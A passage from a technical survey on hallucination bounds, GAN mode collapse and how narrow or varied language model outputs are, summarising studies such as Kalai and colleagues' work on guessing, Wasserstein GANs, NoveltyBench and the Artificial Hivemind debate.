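Suppose that 200,000 facts appear exactly once in a million training documents, which makes the monofact rate 20%. Suppose also that there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact and that miscalibration is 5%. The bound is then 20% − 5% − 0.03% − 0.7%, or about 14.3%. With perfect calibration it would be about 19.3%. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) notes that the last two terms are negligible for realistic amounts of data, so the monofact rate and miscalibration largely determine the result.

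More data may not remove the problem, because in many natural distributions a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once no matter how large the sample is. But the bound does not imply that a model will make errors about facts that appear many times, or about arithmetic, where it can learn the rule. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published articles are probably mentioned several times in the training data, so invented references must have some other cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

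The theorem also explains how a model can avoid errors by being narrow. A model that only repeats its training documents makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because it gives zero probability to facts that will make up a fifth of new documents. To be calibrated, it must give probability to statements it hasn't seen, and it cannot tell which of those are true.

### The option of saying "I don't know"

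One objection is that a model doesn't have to guess. Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to calibrated models, and they expect post-training to reduce errors while making models somewhat less calibrated. Ganju and colleagues cite them as arguing that hallucination is inevitable, a reading they explicitly reject.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". It first relates generation to the easier task of classifying statements as valid or invalid. Any language model can be used for this task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when generating is at least twice its error rate when classifying. If it misclassifies 10% of statements in an even mix of valid and invalid ones, at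 least about 20% of what it generates will be wrong.

For arbitrary facts, they replace the monofact rate with the *singleton rate* s, which is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If each question has E possible wrong answers, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration at a single probability threshold. This improves on the earlier formula for facts with relatively few wrong alternatives. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the third term of the earlier formula would be 300/364, or 82%, and the bound would be useless. In the new formula, with 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%. They also give a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher.

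Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, the models that pretraining produces. Standard pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by rescaling some of its probabilities. A system that looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of its training text. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model was less so, although the theorem uses a somewhat different kind of calibration.

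Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame the errors that survive post-training partly on scoring. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, guessing a birthday raises the expected score even though the chance of being right is only 1 in 365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring. They suggest telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a blind guess at a birthday loses almost nine points on average. In the later *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they again attribute unwarranted guessing to both next-word training and tests that reward accuracy alone.

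In the birthday example, a model that stops guessing unknown birthdays loses very little coverage. It gives up one correct answer for every 364 errors it avoids, and it can still state every birthday it has learned. Abstaining would reduce coverage far more in the deadline game. If the target is L^∞, every number the generator leaves out to avoid errors is correct, and its deadline may pass before the examples show this.

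## Why did generative adversarial networks collapse, and was it cured?

The generators in the theorems narrow their output to avoid errors. GANs were not required to avoid errors, yet early ones narrowed their output severely and also made many errors. The cause was how researchers trained them.

### The game between two networks

A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Its discriminator gives each picture, real or generated, a score D(x) between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the picture is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator's parameters to separate real pictures from generated ones and updating the generator's parameters to raise the scores of the pictures it generates.

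Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced GANs in 2014, proved that this game can end with a perfect copy of the data distribution P. For a fixed generator G, the best discriminator gives each picture the score

D*(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + G(x)),

and against that discriminator, the generator does best when G equals P. Padala and Gujar (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, point out that the proof requires networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum after every change to the generator. Neither is possible in practice.

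As Ian Goodfellow explains in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the generator learns about the training pictures only through the scores its own pictures get from the discriminator. If it never makes a certain kind of picture, it gets no score for that kind and so no direct signal that it is missing.

In the four-mode example from the first section, suppose the generator makes only the first mode. The best discriminator gives that mode a score of 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, and the other three a score of 1. The generator can get a score of 1 by moving all its output to the second mode, and spreading it over all three would gain nothing more. Once the discriminator adapts, the second mode scores 0.2 and the first scores 1, so moving again would raise the generator's score. Goodfellow's tutorial reproduces an experiment by Metz and colleagues in which this happened. The data formed several clusters,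 and the generator produced one at a time, moving to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject it.

Goodfellow describes the problem as confusion over which network moves first. If the generator commits to a distribution and the discriminator responds, the generator's best choice is P. If the discriminator commits first, the generator does best by producing only the picture that scores highest. Training in small alternating steps doesn't clearly favor either order, and it often behaves as if the discriminator had moved first. Complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator might make many pictures of the same dog from different angles.

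### Was the loss to blame?

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for the cause in the loss. When the discriminator is the best possible, the original loss measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and G. This divergence is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(G‖M), where M is an equal mix of P and G. It never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), so missing modes can raise the loss only by a limited amount. A generator that covers three of the four modes evenly has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.10 nats, although KL(P‖G) is infinite.

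The original loss also gives the generator little guidance once the discriminator becomes good. Realistic photographs occupy a very thin part of the space of all possible images, and so do the generator's pictures, because it makes them from a fairly short list of random numbers. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that two such thin sets almost never line up, so some discriminator can separate them perfectly. That discriminator's score is flat around each fake, so no small change to the fake improves the score. They confirmed this by freezing partly trained DCGANs and training a new discriminator against each one. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps.

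Practitioners had already switched to a different generator loss, −log D(x), which still gives a strong signal when scores are low. Arjovsky and Bottou show that against the best discriminator, this loss has the same gradient as

KL(G‖P) − 2 · JSD(G‖P),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. KL(G‖P) is lenient about missing modes, as the first section showed, and the subtracted term even pushes the two distributions apart. In the four-mode example, missing one mode again costs about 0.10 nats, while giving any probability to an impossible picture makes the cost infinite. Arjovsky and Bottou conclude that this is why GANs make realistic pictures but drop modes.

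Goodfellow's tutorial gives two reasons to doubt that the choice of divergence explains collapse. First, GANs trained to minimize an approximation of KL(P‖G) still produced only a few modes, although KL(P‖G) is infinite if any mode is missing. Second, KL(G‖P) favors dropping modes only when a model lacks the capacity to cover them all, but GANs drop more modes than their capacity requires. Goodfellow therefore blames the training procedure. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) also reports GANs that learned distributions they should have failed to learn if training worked by steadily reducing a divergence.

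A method called unrolling supports Goodfellow's view. It computes how the discriminator would respond over the next few steps and takes this into account when updating the generator. The generator then gains less from moving all its outputs to one high-scoring picture. Metz and colleagues found that looking ahead ten steps or fewer noticeably reduced mode dropping.

### The Wasserstein distance

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the divergence with the Wasserstein distance. If we picture each probability distribution as a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape G into P, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

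Suppose P is spread evenly along a vertical line segment, and G along an identical segment a distance θ to the right. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is ln 2 for every θ except zero, so moving the segments closer together doesn't reduce it until they coincide. The Wasserstein distance is θ, so any move that brings the segments closer reduces the loss.

In a Wasserstein GAN, a network called a critic replaces the discriminator and estimates this distance. The critic's scores must not change too steeply between similar pictures. Arjovsky and colleagues ensured this by keeping each of the critic's parameters between −0.01 and 0.01, which they call "a clearly terrible way" to do it. A well-trained critic still gives the generator a useful gradient, so they could train the critic more thoroughly before each generator update. They argue that a fully trained critic makes collapse impossible, because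 collapse comes from a generator adapting to a fixed critic. They saw no sign of collapse in generators they trained on pictures of bedrooms.

Looking at samples is a weak test of coverage, though, and the Wasserstein distance can also be small when a rare mode is missing. Leaving out a mode with a probability of one in a thousand may increase the Wasserstein distance by only a thousandth of the distance between that mode and the nearest one the generator covers.

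### What a limited discriminator can't detect

All these arguments assume a nearly optimal discriminator or critic. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) found that a discriminator with only p parameters can barely distinguish real data from the output of a generator that produces a limited number of pictures.

To see why, consider a generator that produces only m pictures, drawn at random from P, all equally often. For any one discriminator, the average score on the m pictures will be close to the average over all of P, just as a poll of enough voters is close to the election result. A network with p parameters has a limited number of meaningfully different settings, so if m is large enough, the two averages are close for every setting at once. No discriminator of that size can then separate the generator from the data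 by more than a small amount ε.

The number of pictures required is about

p log p / ε²,

times a constant. The result applies to the Wasserstein loss as people use it in practice, since the critic is also a network of limited size. More training pictures don't solve the problem, because the limit comes from the number of parameters. The generator's m pictures also don't have to be training pictures, so a generator can have a small support without having memorized anything.

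For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1.4 billion pictures, ignoring the constant factor. That is small compared with the number of possible faces, but no user would notice the limit. So the theorem shows that a GAN can reach a good training loss without covering the full distribution, but it doesn't predict that GANs will often repeat themselves. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai et al., 2018) later showed that a discriminator can in principle ensure diversity if it is good at distinguishing the particular distributions that the generator can produce.

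### Estimating variety from duplicates

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested trained GANs with a method based on birthdays. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible dates. Similarly, if a generator chooses evenly among N pictures, a sample of s pictures contains a duplicate with a probability of about

1 − exp(−s² / 2N).

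The probability of a duplicate passes one half when s is slightly larger than the square root of N. So if samples of s pictures contain a duplicate about half the time, the support contains roughly s² pictures.

A GAN almost never makes exactly the same picture twice, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. A program picked the 20 most similar pairs in each sample, and a person decided whether any were duplicates. *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) notes that the human check rules out false positives. The program may still miss duplicates, which would make the support look larger than it is.

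They tested face generators trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and a generator trained on CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 small pictures in each of ten classes, 5,000 of them for training:

| Generator | Pictures | Sample size for duplicates about half the time | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| Mixture of three DCGANs | Faces | 400 | 160,000 |
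| ALI, which also learns to turn pictures back into random numbers | Faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Airplanes, birds, deer or ships | 500 | 250,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Cats or trucks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Cars or frogs | 50 | 2,500 |

DCGAN's estimated support is smaller than its training set, and the estimates for cars and frogs are about half the number of training pictures in each class. But the duplicates didn't closely resemble any training picture, so the generators hadn't simply memorized the data.

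Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight different sizes. The estimated support grew roughly in proportion to discriminator size and then leveled off. This fits the theory, though they call the test crude.

The birthday test can greatly underestimate the size of the support if a few pictures are very common. Suppose a generator makes one picture 10% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among billions. About 61% of samples of 20 will contain that picture at least twice, and the test will then suggest a support of no more than 400. In the terms of the first section, the test measures concentration and can't distinguish it from missing support.

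The test was inconclusive for a DCGAN trained on three million bedroom pictures. The most similar pairs were all corrupted pictures with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples (about 5%), and the most similar clean pairs didn't look alike. The test was also inconclusive for variational autoencoders, an older type of generator, because their faces were too blurry to compare.

### Counting known modes

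Stacked MNIST doesn't require human judgment because its 1,000 combinations are known in advance. Huang and colleagues compared their full-size model, R3GAN, with published results for other generators. The last column converts each divergence, as in the first section, into the number of combinations that would give the same divergence if a generator produced only those, equally often.

| Model | Combinations found | KL(G‖P) | Equivalent even spread |
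|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 99 | 3.40 | 33 |
| VEEGAN, another early design | 150 | 2.95 | 52 |
| StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN | 940 | 0.42 | 657 |
| WGAN-GP, an improved Wasserstein GAN | 959 | 0.73 | 482 |
| PacGAN | 992 | 0.28 | 756 |
| Adversarial score matching, related to diffusion | 1,000 | 1.49 | 225 |
| DDGAN, a mix of diffusion and GAN | 1,000 | 0.071 | 931 |
| R3GAN | 1,000 | 0.029 | 971 |

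Adversarial score matching produces every combination and StyleGAN2 misses 60, but StyleGAN2's output is more even, which a count of modes alone would not show.

These models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the table which change removed the collapse. Huang and colleagues' experiment with a small network is more informative because only the loss changed. In the classic loss, the discriminator scores real and fake pictures separately. If one boundary separates all the fakes from all the real pictures, the generator can succeed by moving every fake just past it. The modified loss instead depends on the difference between a real picture's score and a fake's, averaged over many pairs. The discriminator then has to keep a boundary near each real picture, and the generator can't satisfy it by moving all its fakes to one place. Sun and colleagues had already shown that the classic loss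 has exponentially many bad solutions in which training can get stuck, and that the paired loss has none that correspond to dropped modes.

Huang and colleagues prove that training with the paired loss alone doesn't always converge, so they add penalties that keep the discriminator's scores from changing too steeply around both real and fake pictures. When they applied the penalty only to real pictures, training failed with either loss. Applying both penalties made training stable with either loss, but only the paired loss recovered all the modes.

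### Recall, and a comparison with diffusion models

Ordinary photographs don't come with a list of modes to check a model's output against. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) reviewed more than 24 numerical measures for such cases and found no consensus on which is best. One problem with asking people to tell real pictures from fakes is that they may favor a model that makes only a few kinds of picture very well.

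Recall is a more direct measure of coverage. A pretrained network converts every picture to a point, with similar pictures close together. We then draw a ball around each generated picture, large enough to reach a few of its nearest generated neighbors. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall inside at least one ball. Precision, which measures realism, is the share of generated pictures that fall inside balls drawn the same way around real ones.

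R3GAN had higher recall than the older GANs. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects and animals, it scored 0.59 at 64 × 64 pixels, compared with 0.48 for BigGAN-deep. On faces at 256 × 256, it scored 0.49 against StyleGAN2's 0.43. The size of the balls depends on the number of samples and on the network that compares them, so a recall of 0.59 doesn't mean that 41% of all kinds of picture are missing. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models under the same conditions.

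Diffusion models, the natural comparison for GANs, learn to remove noise from pictures and generate new ones by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many steps. During training, a diffusion model has to restore noisy versions of every training picture, so it can't ignore one kind without raising its loss. Many diffusion models reach a recall of about 0.63 on ImageNet at 64 × 64, slightly above R3GAN's 0.59. At 32 × 32, R3GAN also scored 0.63, about the same as the diffusion model ADM. By this measure, the best GANs nearly match diffusion models on small pictures. Huang and colleagues didn't test R3GAN on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating pictures from text.

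The diffusion models in these comparisons typically run their network tens or hundreds of times per picture. Developers often distill such a model into one that needs only a few steps, or tune it toward pictures that people prefer. Both procedures introduce a new training objective, which could lower recall again even though diffusion training itself covers the data well. Some distillation methods use a discriminator or minimize KL(G‖P), either of which can penalize missing modes only weakly. A preference score rewards pictures that people like, but it doesn't by itself penalize a model for no longer making the others.

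### Collapse without the pressure to avoid errors

In the theorems, a generator leaves out correct strings because it has no evidence that they are safe. A lack of evidence can't explain DCGAN's result on Stacked MNIST, because its discriminator had access to examples of every combination the generator missed.

Collapsed GANs also didn't reliably produce realistic pictures. Arjovsky and colleagues report that standard GANs sometimes collapsed to a single nonsensical picture, and the bedroom generator repeated a corrupted one. Wider coverage didn't require less realistic pictures either. On faces, R3GAN has higher recall than StyleGAN2 and a better Fréchet inception distance (2.75 against 3.78; lower is better), a standard score that reflects both realism and variety.

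The −log D loss comes closest to the trade-off in the theorems, since it penalizes impossible pictures much more than missing modes. But even this loss is lowest when G equals P, so it doesn't make validity and breadth incompatible. GANs collapsed because their losses and limited discriminators penalized missing modes too little, and because each network kept adapting to the other's latest change.

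## How narrow are the outputs of language models?

Researchers can list every combination in Stacked MNIST but not every good joke or story, so they have to measure the variety of a language model's output indirectly. Their results depend heavily on what they count as a different answer and what they compare the model with.

### Distinct answers in ten tries

The simplest method is to repeat a prompt and count the different answers. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,100 prompts that have many good answers. They wrote 100 of the prompts themselves, such as requests for a riddle, an African capital or the roll of an imaginary 20-sided die. The other 1,000 came from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each of 20 models answered every prompt ten times.

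Two answers counted as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot but new character names did not count as different. The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with their labels on 79 of the other 100 pairs.

A second score, utility, also reflects quality. It assumes that after each answer the user has an 80% chance of asking for another, so later answers matter less:

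utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^10) · Σ p^(i−1) · u_i

Here p is 0.8, the sum runs over the ten answers, and u_i is the quality rating of answer i, from 1 to 10, or zero if the answer repeats an earlier one. A model scores 10 if it gives ten different perfect answers, but 2.24 if it gives the same perfect answer ten times.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
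| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |

The leading models of the time gave fewer than three distinct answers in ten. Larger models in a family tended to be less varied, though the largest Llama was more varied than the 70-billion-parameter one. The smallest Llama gave the most distinct answers but had a lower utility score than GPT-4o, which implies that many of the Llama's answers were poor.

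Ten answers are too few to show what a model can't produce. Generator B from the first section can make all four modes, but because it makes one of them 97% of the time, it would average only 1.29 distinct answers in ten tries. The number of distinct answers therefore measures how concentrated a model's outputs are. This is still useful, since few users ask the same question more than ten times.

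### The Artificial Hivemind

A model can also be narrow because it gives the same answers as every other model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for repetition within and across models. They collected 26,000 open-ended English prompts from ChatGPT conversations and drew a smaller benchmark from them. They then tested more than 70 models on the benchmark, collecting 50 responses per model to each prompt.

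They converted each response to an embedding instead of sorting the responses into kinds, then measured the cosine similarity of pairs. This similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The method works for any text and needs no human labels, but the number is hard to interpret by itself. A similarity of 0.8 could come from two versions of one idea or from two different ideas in similar words.

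When a model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity among its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a sampling rule designed to increase variety, but 81% of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8.

To compare models with each other, they pooled the responses of 25 models to each prompt, 1,250 per prompt, and picked out the 50 most alike. On average those 50 came from about eight models, and for some prompts from more than ten. They would all have come from one model if every model had its own style and ideas. In one case, two models gave the same response, character for character.

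Some of this repetition may come from the sampling settings. The main tests sampled each token only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 90% of the probability. If generator B's four modes were single tokens, this rule would remove three of them and turn it into generator A. Zhang and colleagues avoided such cut-offs, but they note that most commercial services by default use them or a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. So users may see less variety than the models could produce.

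### Is time a river or a weaver?

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that responses from 25 models formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They added eleven other topics, such as love, travel and the Internet, and collected 9,000 responses in all.

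The two clusters came from a plot that reduces the embeddings to two dimensions. In the new data, those two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, and it took 60 to 110 dimensions to reach 90%. Even in two dimensions, Schaeffer and colleagues could see about six groups for the topic of time. They also applied three clustering methods to the full embeddings. The methods disagreed widely, but they found at least 4 clusters for every topic and as many as 52. Jiang and colleagues shared responses from 43 of their original models, and the same methods found between 4 and 44 clusters in those.

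As a more direct check, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what each of the 750 responses about time compared time to, from the text alone. Some responses got several labels because they offered several metaphors.

| Comparison | Share of the 750 new responses |
|---|---|
| River | 80.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |

The river appeared in 90.2% of the original responses, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Both sets had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, with no second main cluster.

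This corrects the description in *Artificial Hivemind*, but it hardly shows that the models are varied. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate an effective number of metaphors by raising e to the entropy of the metaphors' shares, as the previous section did for Stacked MNIST. The result is 6.23 across all labels, but only 1.86 among the 617 responses that used a single metaphor. An even split between rivers and weavers would give 2. Most of the rare metaphors came from lists, and five of the 15 models produced most of those lists.

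Time was also a favorable example. Of the twelve topics, it had the least variety within each model and the third least when the models were pooled. On average, the most common idea for each topic made up 48% of the responses that the labeling model could classify. That is lower than 80%, but still high for answers from 15 models from three companies.

### A stricter baseline

The second criticism is that Jiang and colleagues judged similarity against too low a baseline. They compared pairs of responses to the same prompt with pairs of responses to different prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11 and exceed 0.8 in only about one case in 2,000. A slogan for an invented religion and an essay about oxygen, for example, share no subject, vocabulary or format. Against that baseline, any group of people who stayed on topic would also look like a hivemind.

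Schaeffer and colleagues used a harder baseline: responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. They identified different ideas in the original models' responses by clustering embeddings for 50 prompts and, separately, by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas for 15 prompts.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
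|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labeled ideas | 0.703 | 20% |
| Same prompt, all pairs, with min-p | not given | 61.2% |

Two different ideas often have a similarity of 0.7 or more simply because they answer the same question. But the shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity, because pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

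The harder baseline may be too high, since it consists of models' responses. If all models phrase metaphors in a similar way, their responses will be more similar even when the ideas differ, which would raise the baseline and hide some real narrowness. Schaeffer and colleagues found that shared style adds almost nothing to the similarity of responses on unrelated topics, but they couldn't rule out an effect among responses on the same topic.

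The finding about eight models has no proper baseline either. If the models were completely interchangeable, the 50 most similar responses would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows how many of 25 people would contribute to a similar group of responses.

Comparing the models with people would help most, because the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and a model that uses it constantly could be copying people accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from online workers, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models and discarded them.

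One reexamination of the Artificial Hivemind argues that the published evidence doesn't establish it, but adds, "We do not resolve whether the Artificial Hivemind is real." The study reproduced one of the main measurements behind the claim. In its newer set of models, the average similarity between outputs from the same model was 0.805, so the effect persists in newer models, though its meaning is unclear.

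Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, though the revision isn't a direct reply to the critique and doesn't cite it. They now call the weaver cluster "secondary" and concede that the river-and-weaver contrast may be too simple and that embeddings may miss some creative variation. They still describe the hivemind effect as pronounced.

### Comparisons with people

A few studies include human answers for comparison. One is the one-word survey from the first section, in which models chose "oak" far more often than American students did. For *NoveltyBench*, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had composed. They all worked or studied at the same institution, so they were probably less varied than the general public, but their answers still varied more than those of most of the models.

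Rewritten texts can also be compared with their human originals. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. When language models polished or rewrote texts, the main content survived, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. This corresponds to a drop of about 11% to 29% in standard deviation, the square root of variance.

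*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models revised the same essays using the same expert feedback. People wrote the essays in 2021, before language models were in wide use. Human revisions were small and moved the essays in different directions. The models' revisions were larger and mostly moved the essays in the same direction, toward a region of the embedding space that contained no human essays, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. The plot showing this is a two-dimensional projection, so it has the same weakness as the plot of rivers and weavers. In a separate experiment where people wrote essays, heavy use of a model raised the number of essays that took no side on the question by nearly 70%.

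The results on content and style can seem contradictory, but they come from different tasks. Sourati and colleagues studied rewriting, where a person supplies the content, and found that the content survived while the style became more uniform. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 25 measures and found that different models share meaning but differ in form, which embedding similarity hides. A model answering an open-ended prompt has to choose the content itself, so it could pick the same ideas as other models and still have a recognizable style.

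### When the right distribution is known

For a few tasks, researchers have a complete list of valid answers. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to name a random US state or to write a string of random digits. A string of three digits has 1,000 valid answers, all of which should be equally likely. The researchers could calculate the probability of every answer from the model's output probabilities instead of relying on a small sample.

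They define validity as the total probability of the valid answers. Diversity is

e^H / |V|,

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over valid answers only, and |V| is the number of valid answers. Diversity is 1 when all valid answers are equally likely. Generator B, with four valid modes, has a validity of 1 but a diversity of only 0.30, barely above the minimum of 0.25.

Across 14 models, high validity and high diversity were hard to get together for two reasons. One is the shape of the distribution. A few valid tokens get nearly all the probability, many other valid tokens get very little, and after them comes a long tail that includes thousands of invalid tokens. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution and gives the less likely valid tokens more probability. But it also raises the probability of the invalid ones, and there are so many of them that their total grows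 quickly.

The other reason is *order*. Some invalid tokens are more probable than some valid ones, so no cut-off can keep all the valid tokens and exclude all the invalid ones. The researchers measured this on open-ended prompts by forcing a model to continue with a particular token, letting it finish the text, and having another model judge the result. In one story written by Qwen3.5-35B, they found valid tokens far down the ranking, among many invalid ones. Larger models ranked tokens slightly better, but when they required 80% of the tokens above the cut-off to be valid, models of every size lost most of the valid continuations.

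For the US states, Llama 3.1 8B ranked every valid token above every invalid one, so its only problem was the uneven probabilities. At each step, the researchers gave the model a cut-off equal to the number of valid next tokens, without saying which tokens those were. With this cut-off and a suitable temperature, the model achieved perfect validity and perfect diversity. The same cut-off didn't solve the problem for random digits.

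Small losses of diversity multiply over a long text. Suppose each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the one ranked above it, all the valid tokens rank at the top, and temperature is the only control. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if the text has m points with more than one valid choice, diversity is at most e^(−mc). As the permitted share of invalid output approaches zero, c approaches ln 2, so each choice at least halves the diversity. After ten choices, it would be at most about 0.1%. The researchers assume this pattern of probabilities for convenience, and real distributions follow it only roughly. In their tests with strings of two, three and four digits, the trade-off between diversity and validity got worse as the strings got longer.

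GPT-5.5 shows a similar problem in ordinary use. When asked for a random city anywhere in the world, it repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile". An even spread is the right standard when the request is for a random choice, but often not for stories or opinions, where some good answers may be better or more common than others. A model that imitated people perfectly would name some trees far more often than others.

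### Models that are too varied

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use human answers as the standard instead of an even spread. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

C(q) = Σ q(a)²,

where q(a) is the probability of answer a. They divide the model's collision probability by the human one to get a ratio R. If R is 2, the model has in effect half as many choices as people do, and if R is below 1, the model is more varied than people. For generator B and its four-mode target, the probabilities are 94% and 25%, so R is about 3.8.

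They tested four small models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, on questions from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed answers. For three of the models, the median R was between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey, so their answers had roughly one third to two thirds of the variety of human answers. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level.

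The pattern changed on programming problems. Exact matches between programs are rare, so the researchers measured how similar the programs' structures were, ignoring comments, formatting and variable names. They compared 32 programs per problem from each model with people's Python submissions that an automatic judge had accepted. Programs from both Gemma models were less varied than people's, but those from both Qwen models were more varied. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64.

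The extra variety on code isn't necessarily useful. The human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be readable as Python, so some of the difference may come from wrong programs. The result does show that a model can be too narrow for one task and too varied for another, since Qwen3.5-4B was among the three narrow models on the surveys.

A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that a model matches people. If 80% of people answer yes and 20% answer no, a model that reverses these figures has the same collision probability. The opposite inference is safer. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

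|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q),

where p is the human distribution. If the divergence is only 0.01 nats, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. A model that closely matches its target therefore can't be much too narrow or much too varied, and in their experiments enough fine-tuning on human answers brought all four models closer to the human level.

### Solving problems in many attempts

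On mathematics and programming problems, variety matters mainly because it gives a model more chances to find a correct solution. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and a second problem 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. If each model gets 256 attempts at each problem and needs only one correct answer, the base model averages about 96% and the trained model only 50%, because it still never solves the second problem.

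*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better when k was small, but their base models solved more problems when k was large. The paper concluded that the training it examined made existing solutions more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning.

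*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) came to a different conclusion after much longer training on a wider range of tasks. Its trained model beat the base model over a wide range of k and solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. So reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a loss at large k. The loss may depend on how long the training lasts and what it includes.

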